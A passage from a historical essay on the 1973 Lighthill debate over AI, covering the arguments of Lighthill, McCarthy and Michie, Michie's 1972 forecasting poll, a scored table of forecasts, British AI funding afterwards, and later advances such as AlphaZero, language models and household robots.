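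These ideas partly answer Lighthill's worry about large knowledge bases, since a program that can check the world has less to store and fewer possibilities to consider. But the program still has to choose the right model from all those it has. The ideas also show psychology helping people to build a robot, whereas Lighthill had asked for evidence that building robots helped psychologists or automation engineers.

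### Lighthill's rejoinders and the audience

Lighthill spoke from a lectern on a raised platform while his three opponents sat below him. In *How to fail and be successful*, Di Tomaso (2021) says the arrangement reminded him of a courtroom drama. Lighthill stated his case in the first half, and his opponents tried to rebut it in the discussion afterward. Di Tomaso thought their defence appeared weak. *Lecture 9*, by contrast, is openly hostile to Lighthill and calls his report a rant.

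According to the course notes, Lighthill argued that machine learning yields only the human intuition people put into it. Michie had already answered this argument in *Nature*. Samuel's draughts program learned to play at the level of a good county player, far better than Samuel himself, and Michie thought this helped to discredit the cruder versions of "you only get out what you put in". But Samuel had chosen which features of a position the program could use, so its success shows that a machine can exceed its programmer's skill but not whether it could do so without the programmer's understanding of the game.

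Lighthill did not change his mind about the bridge. In a 1986 interview that Michie quotes, he described his purpose as "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists, so that each side could develop as it needed to. Michie replied that AI consisted of this cooperation.

Members of the audience also took part, including Christopher Strachey, a computer scientist who had written a program that composed love letters. Lighthill had thanked Strachey in the report, along with David Levy, the chess player who had bet against McCarthy.

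### What they forecast

In 1968 Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, bet McCarthy and Michie £250 each that no computer program would beat him in a match within ten years. A program would have to play far above amateur standard to win, because Levy had since become an international master. McCarthy's bet was a fairly bold forecast, but his review was more cautious. He did not see how to set a date by which programs must be able to use the patterns he thought master-level chess required.

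McCarthy was even less willing to predict when human-level AI would arrive. He believed it was probably possible but required fundamental discoveries, and in 1972 he thought the wait could be five years or five hundred. According to Di Tomaso's account of the broadcast, McCarthy maintained that machine intelligence could be achieved in a manageable time with the tools of the day. This conflicts with what McCarthy wrote before and after the debate, and his own writings are better evidence of his view.

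Michie was more optimistic, though about something more limited. In *Nature* he set out seven things that a laboratory "working model" of a general system should be able to do:

- form an internal representation of its surroundings
- use this representation to make plans
- look for information that tells it which branch of a plan to follow
- recover when a plan fails
- cope with complex and badly structured surroundings
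- accept new goals and work out its own approach to them
- learn from past successes and failures by revising and extending its representation

By these tests, the computer that guided Apollo spacecraft to the Moon was not intelligent. It did well only on the third, because its world was simple enough to describe with a few equations. A walk to the tobacconist would be much harder, since somebody might have locked the front door or blocked the stairs. Michie wrote that complete working models "at the most primitive level" seemed not very far off. He gave no date, and treated how much longer near-human performance would take as a separate question.

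Michie cited a 1972 poll in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. He published the answers only as a graph, which AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* interprets as a roughly even split between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Grace (2015) noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong. Since 43 years had passed, just over a quarter of respondents must have chosen 20 years or less.

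Of the respondents who answered on the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found that McCarthy, Michie and Gregory all predicted risks from machine intelligence around the time of a 1972 conference at Lake Como, but put off doing anything about them.

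The poll came out in February 1973, so Michie could have cited it in the debate. Neither Di Tomaso nor *Lecture 9* mentions it, which is only slight evidence that he did not. It would have helped him because it made AI researchers look more cautious than the unnamed scientists in the Lighthill report, one of whom had described AI as "another step in the general process of evolution". The letters' talk of an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s was far bolder than most answers to the poll. Their date of 2000 for machines to overtake people was less unusual, since anyone who expected human-level systems within 20 years expected them by 1992. The view Lighthill had found was a real one, but only a minority held it, and neither McCarthy nor Michie endorsed it.

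### The argument about generality

Michie came closest to answering Lighthill's argument that the success of specialised programs had brought a general one no closer. He reported that each of his seven abilities already existed in some experimental system, and that some systems had most of them. This is evidence of progress, but it does not show that the abilities would work together in one machine with a large store of knowledge, which Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent.

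One of Michie's own examples shows how much remained to be done. Two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares. A program that tries arrangements one by one has an enormous number to check, and the search soon becomes hopeless as the board grows. But the two missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

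The right knowledge makes a search unnecessary on a board of any even size, but a person, not a program, noticed that the colours mattered. Michie said that researchers were still looking for ways to make a program apply such facts automatically, and that nobody had devised a program that could invent such helpful representations itself. He also called inductive generalisation, drawing general lessons from particular cases, the most interesting and least understood of the abilities.

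Michie and McCarthy therefore largely agreed with Lighthill about what programs could not yet do, but disagreed about whether this was a reason to stop the research. If AI was a science with its own questions, as McCarthy argued, a central unsolved problem was a reason to do more research, even if nobody could build a general-purpose robot for a very long time. This was a strong reply to Lighthill's case against category B, but it gave viewers little reason to expect such a robot.

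## How the forecasts turned out

Lighthill was right that nobody would build a machine with general intelligence by 2000, although scientists had told him to expect one. He was much less accurate about particular tasks. By 1998 computers were reading handwritten cheques, taking dictation and translating web pages, and AI had not split up as he had predicted. Since then, programs that learn have avoided much of the combinatorial explosion. General-purpose programs now exist, but general-purpose robots are still experimental.

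| Who | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and Michie | A chess program would beat David Levy in a match | 1978 | Wrong: Levy won |
| McCarthy | Master-level chess would need more than better search | None | Mostly wrong by 1983 |
| Lighthill | No highly general system that learns and handles a large store of knowledge | 2000 | Right |
| Lighthill | Category B would wither and AI would split | 1997 | Mostly wrong |
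| Lighthill | Handwriting "appears completely out of reach" | None | Mostly right in 1990, wrong by 1998 |
| Lighthill | Programs could learn to recognise different speakers' words only from a tiny vocabulary | None | Wrong by 1997 |
| Lighthill | Poor prospects for commercially valuable translation | None | Wrong by 1990 |
| Lighthill | The 1970s were too early for teaching in natural language | 1980 | Right |
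| Scientists who wrote to Lighthill | An all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale | 1980s | Wrong |
| Scientists who wrote to Lighthill | Machines more intelligent than people | 2000 | Wrong |
| About a quarter of Michie's poll | Adult human-level AI within 20 years | 1992 | Wrong |
| Michie | Primitive working models of a general system were not very far off | None | Too vague to score |
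| McCarthy | Human-level AI could take 5 years or 500 | 2472 | Not settled |

### Chess

Levy won the bet in Toronto in August and September 1978, when he beat Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, by 3½ points to 1½. Levy was an international master, and the program won one game and drew another, so it was already well above the county club standard that Lighthill had reported in 1972. McCarthy and Michie were about a decade early. Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, beat Levy 4–0 in 1989.

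McCarthy had also expected that a program would need to recognise "chess ideas" to play like a master. Belle, a Bell Labs machine with special chess circuits, earned a US master's rating in 1983 mainly by searching fast. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½, examining about 200 million positions a second.

Lighthill had made no forecast about chess, though he chose the game as a test. Deep Blue fits his account in some ways, since its builders wrote the evaluation function themselves and tuned it with help from grandmasters, and the machine could only play chess. But he gave readers no reason to think that speed would take computers so far. If speed doubles every two years, computers become about 5,800 times faster in 25 years. With good pruning, each extra move multiplies the work by about six, so this speedup adds only about five moves of search (log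 5,800 / log 6 = 4.8). Together with better chips and programming, that was enough to beat the world champion.

### Handwriting, speech and translation

Martin Lam, a former British civil servant, reviewed Lighthill's verdicts one by one in 1990. Michie replied to Lam's article, *Lighthill 17 years on*, with an article of the same name.

Lam found that Lighthill was still mostly right about handwriting. The exceptions were Japanese systems that read clearly written characters and programs that verified signatures. No product could recognise continuous speech, though companies showed visitors prototypes that took measured dictation with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words.

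Machine translation had gone better than Lighthill expected. The European Commission was developing Systran, a commercially available program, to translate its official papers, with people correcting the results. Systran once translated "satellite channel" for Lam as "Manche de satellite", as if it referred to the English Channel. Lam thought the program owed little to AI, since it depended on ever larger dictionaries. This fits Lighthill's view that translation needs a great deal of stored knowledge, but he was wrong to think this would keep such programs from being commercially valuable.

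Handwriting and speech recognition followed within a few years. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which went on sale in 1997, took continuous dictation on a personal computer. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a commercial system that read several million bank cheques a day. It used a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Training on examples adjusts the strengths of the connections, and this is how the network learned which features of a handwritten character mattered, so nobody had to specify them.

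Both systems depended on learning from large numbers of examples, which Lighthill had thought feasible in speech only for something like the ten digits. He misjudged which tasks were hopeless, but he did expect good progress in category A wherever researchers worked closely with the people who would use the results, and a cheque reader for banks is that kind of success. He also wrote that striking successes were not to be expected in all areas of category A within 25 years, which allows for success in some of them.

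### The forecasts for 2000

In 2000 the best chess and dictation programs could not do each other's tasks. Nobody had a system that learned across many subjects and used a large store of knowledge well. This was Lighthill's most important forecast, and he made it when able scientists were telling him the opposite.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in the early 1980s, was a well-funded attempt to speed up progress in AI. Lam reported that a conference at the end of 1988 confirmed that most of the project's goals would take far longer than planned, if they were attainable at all. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (1990), another reply to Lam, McCarthy thought some of these goals required conceptual advances that nobody could schedule "with any amount of money".

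McCarthy also repeated his estimate that human-level AI would take between 5 and 500 years. A range this wide is little use to a funding body, but it has held up better than the bolder forecasts. Even the people in Michie's 1972 poll who chose 50 years were too early, since no system had adult human-level intelligence in all areas by 2022.

### British funding after the report

Michie pointed out that the SRC's own Computing Science Committee had reviewed AI in June 1972 and earmarked machine intelligence for increased support. Nobody referred Lighthill's report to the SRC's council, so on paper the SRC remained committed to this plan. In practice, Michie wrote, the Freddy robot project was axed in February 1973. This was before the debate, so the broadcast cannot have been the cause.

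Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, described a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics that lasted a decade. Howe had led one of Edinburgh's research groups and later headed its AI department. After a university review in 1974, Michie moved to a small separate unit, Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex, and most of the others formed a Department of Artificial Intelligence. By 1979 the department had only four academic staff, according to Williams (2024). Michie recalled that many trained researchers emigrated because their funding had collapsed, and that the most gifted were the most likely to leave.

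How far the damage spread is less clear. Bundy (2019), who joined Edinburgh in 1971, blames the report for a drastic reduction in funding across the world in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*. McCarthy, who worked in the United States, doubted that the report had done much harm "except to the British competitive position". He put more weight on the Mansfield Amendment, an American law of the early 1970s that restricted the Defense Department to research with direct military relevance. McCarthy was better placed to judge American funding, and the amendment could have reduced it regardless of what Lighthill wrote.

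Britain's next major effort began with a review meeting in September 1982, described in the overview attached to the *Lighthill 1973 Report*. Needham, who had basically agreed with Lighthill ten years earlier, reported on British AI research the following month with another Cambridge academic, Peter Swinnerton-Dyer. Agar notes that they recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

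The money came from the Alvey programme, which the government launched in 1983 in response to the Fifth Generation project. The policy researcher Erik Arnold described Alvey's AI component as an attempt to restore Britain's strong position. Backers called this component "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" to avoid the taint of Lighthill's review, according to Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018). Edinburgh's AI department soon grew from 4 academic staff to 15. An official reviewer estimated that Alvey had added 150 to 200 professional staff to academic AI research in Britain.

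With Alvey, the British government was responding to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which itself drew on British work. In the lean years, David Warren had developed a version of the programming language Prolog at Edinburgh, and Howe says it strongly influenced the Japanese project.

### Did AI split?

When Lighthill's 25-year forecast period ended in 1997, AI still had its own departments, journals and conferences. Lighthill had expected automation and the study of the mind to separate, but in 1998 Edinburgh, the university at the centre of the dispute, merged Artificial Intelligence, Cognitive Science and Computer Science into a single School of Informatics.

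Researchers did specialise, as Lighthill predicted. Those working on vision, speech and robotics developed their own methods and often had closer links with industry than with each other. But important ideas still passed between engineering and the study of the mind. In *Reply to Lam*, Jackson gave the example of expert systems, programs that apply many rules taken from human specialists. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had used such rules to model how people solve problems, and their techniques for studying people later helped researchers extract rules from specialists. Jackson thought this work had inspired DENDRAL and the medical program MYCIN. Lighthill could count DENDRAL as a category A success only by leaving out where its methods came from.

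Another example is neural networks, which Lighthill discussed under category C as models of the brain. Lam observed that by the late 1980s computer scientists were using simplified versions to recognise patterns, while psychologists had little hope of simulating real networks of nerve cells. McCarthy insisted that the learning methods rested on mathematics rather than on observations of the brain. He was right about the methods, but the original idea for neural networks came from biology.

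Lighthill's report may have made his forecast more accurate in Britain than elsewhere. Michie argued that Alvey officials felt able to support "machine" work or "brain" work but not the bridge between them, and that machine learning did not fit easily into their programme. Lam denied that the forecast was self-fulfilling, since AI research was worldwide. Michie answered that Britain had been doing a substantial share of the best work in 1973. Lam replied that no one could test whether AI would have thrived without Lighthill. American companies also had an "AI winter", which Lighthill did not cause. Lam cited a *Wall Street Journal* report of July 1990 that annual AI sales were only in the hundreds of millions of dollars, though some market researchers had expected them to reach $4 billion.

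### Lighthill's verdict on himself

In February 1986 *Machine Intelligence News* published an interview with Lighthill under the title "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast". He had some grounds for this. The commercial successes of the 1980s were specialised and relied heavily on human knowledge. XCON, for example, used thousands of rules to work out which components belonged in a customer's computer. Nobody was close to building a general system. But the government was then paying to expand AI research, under another name, and some of the field's most successful methods owed much to the category he had expected to wither.

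Lam reached a similar but more cautious conclusion four years later, that Lighthill had been right about "probably more things" than he had been wrong about. He thought Lighthill had underestimated how much specialist knowledge and logical short cuts could reduce the search a program had to do. He also credited faster computers for XCON's ability to handle 20,000 to 30,000 rules. Jackson instead credited Charles Forgy's RETE method for matching rules to facts efficiently. If Jackson was right, researchers had found a general way to manage a large store of rules, which Lighthill's argument implied would be very hard.

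Karen Sparck Jones, in *Re Lam*, thought critics had ignored how few people worked on AI. Cambridge had about 25 times as many graduate students in biology as in AI. Lam replied that molecular biology attracted students because it had delivered results. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps much in deciding whether AI's problems could be solved.

McCarthy had also asked for patience during the debate. In 1990 he recalled pointing out that people had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for 100 years without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence, which left McCarthy "completely floored". McCarthy wrote that others in Lighthill's field had not given up and had since made considerable advances.

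Lam's own judgement looks weakest on machine learning. He wrote that few people still believed AI was destined to surpass human capability. After the replies he conceded that neural networks "may be more useful than I say", but he still doubted that they could do everything people claimed. Jackson had complained that Lam left out the decade's progress in machine learning. The omission was serious because machine learning later produced the general programs that Lighthill and Lam thought so remote.

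### General-purpose programs

Large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, come closest to the general-purpose program that Lighthill thought remote. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, whereas the theorem-proving programs that had disappointed Lighthill relied on formal logic.

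A single model, such as one of those behind ChatGPT, can also translate a letter, explain a contract and write a computer program. Such models can work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps. A coding agent, for example, reads a program, changes it, runs tests and uses the results to correct its mistakes. It therefore does some of what Michie wanted from a working model of a general system, such as making plans and recovering when they fail. Lighthill did not expect highly general systems of this kind in the 20th century, and they arrived within about 25 years of its end.

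### How learning reduced the search

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how learning can reduce a search. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games and no evaluation function. Its neural network takes a position as input and produces an estimate of who will win and a probability for each legal move, which measures how promising the move seems.

AlphaZero follows one line of play after another, and at each position on the way it chooses the move with the highest value of

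Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result in the search so far, and P is the probability the network assigns to it. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move there, and c sets the weight given to exploration. Before the search has tried a move, n is zero, so whether it tries the move depends largely on P. As n grows, the second term shrinks, and the search keeps trying the move only if its results are good.

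AlphaZero then plays against itself. After each game, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search selected most often, and its estimates towards the actual result. The improved network makes the search better, which gives the network better examples to learn from. If the network concentrates on three moves in each position, looking eight moves ahead means examining 6,561 lines instead of trillions.

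In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), David Silver, Thomas Hubert and colleagues found that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It had learned its own heuristics, whereas Lighthill had argued on the assumption that programs would not do so.

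Language models avoid a similar explosion. They write one word or fragment of a word at a time, and with 50,000 fragments to choose from, there are about 10^470 possible passages of 100 fragments. At each step, a model's network gives most of the probability to a few continuations, so the model never lists all the possible passages. Lighthill also feared that every addition to a program's knowledge would create more combinations to consider. A neural network stores its knowledge in the strengths of its connections, so a network of a given size needs about the same amount of computation to produce the next fragment however many facts it has learned.

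The combinatorial explosion can still make hard problems take a lot of computation, because a program may have to try many approaches before it finds one that works. But the network guides much of the search, and its makers do a large part of the computation for this once, during training.

Lighthill's point about human knowledge still partly holds. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they depend on human intelligence even more than DENDRAL did. But nobody has to study each subject and turn it into rules. The same training covers chemistry, law and cookery, which undermines his inference that success in one subject would help little with any other.

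Michie had already explained why learning from examples might work better than asking experts for rules. He quoted a psychologist's observation that a skilled typist can type the alphabet in a few seconds but needs several minutes to fill in the letters on a diagram of the keyboard. A program that learns from what people do can pick up knowledge that they would struggle to describe to an interviewer.

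AlphaZero is a stronger counterexample to the claim that a program's skill must come from people, since it learned chess without any human games. But people supplied the exact rules, and every game ended in a clear result. In mathematics, a proof checker can similarly verify a program's proofs, though most practical work has no such check.

### General-purpose robots

Robots have progressed more slowly than programs. They have to see, balance and handle objects, and there is far less recorded experience of these tasks to learn from than text.

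Several carmakers have tried humanoid robots in their factories. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, for example, a robot from the company Figure placed sheet-metal parts in a fixture. This is much more advanced than Freddy's work with a toy car, but it is still one kind of job. Factory work also demands great reliability. A robot that handled each part correctly 95% of the time, with independent failures, would get through 20 parts without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

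Language models can make robots more general by planning their actions. In 2022 Google researchers introduced SayCan, which used a language model to rate how much each of a robot's skills would help with a request, such as dealing with a spilled drink. Other trained networks estimated which skills the robot could carry out from where it was. The language model provided a great deal of information about household tasks that nobody had written down for the robot, but the robot could still use only the skills it had been given.

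Homes are a harder test than production lines because every home is different. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The robots, controlled by its model π0.5, had to deal with unfamiliar furniture and objects, much as Michie had wanted a robot to cope with a blocked staircase on the way to the tobacconist. The training data did cover the kinds of chores they did, such as putting dishes in a sink. None of these three results demonstrates a robot that can do most of the physical work people do.
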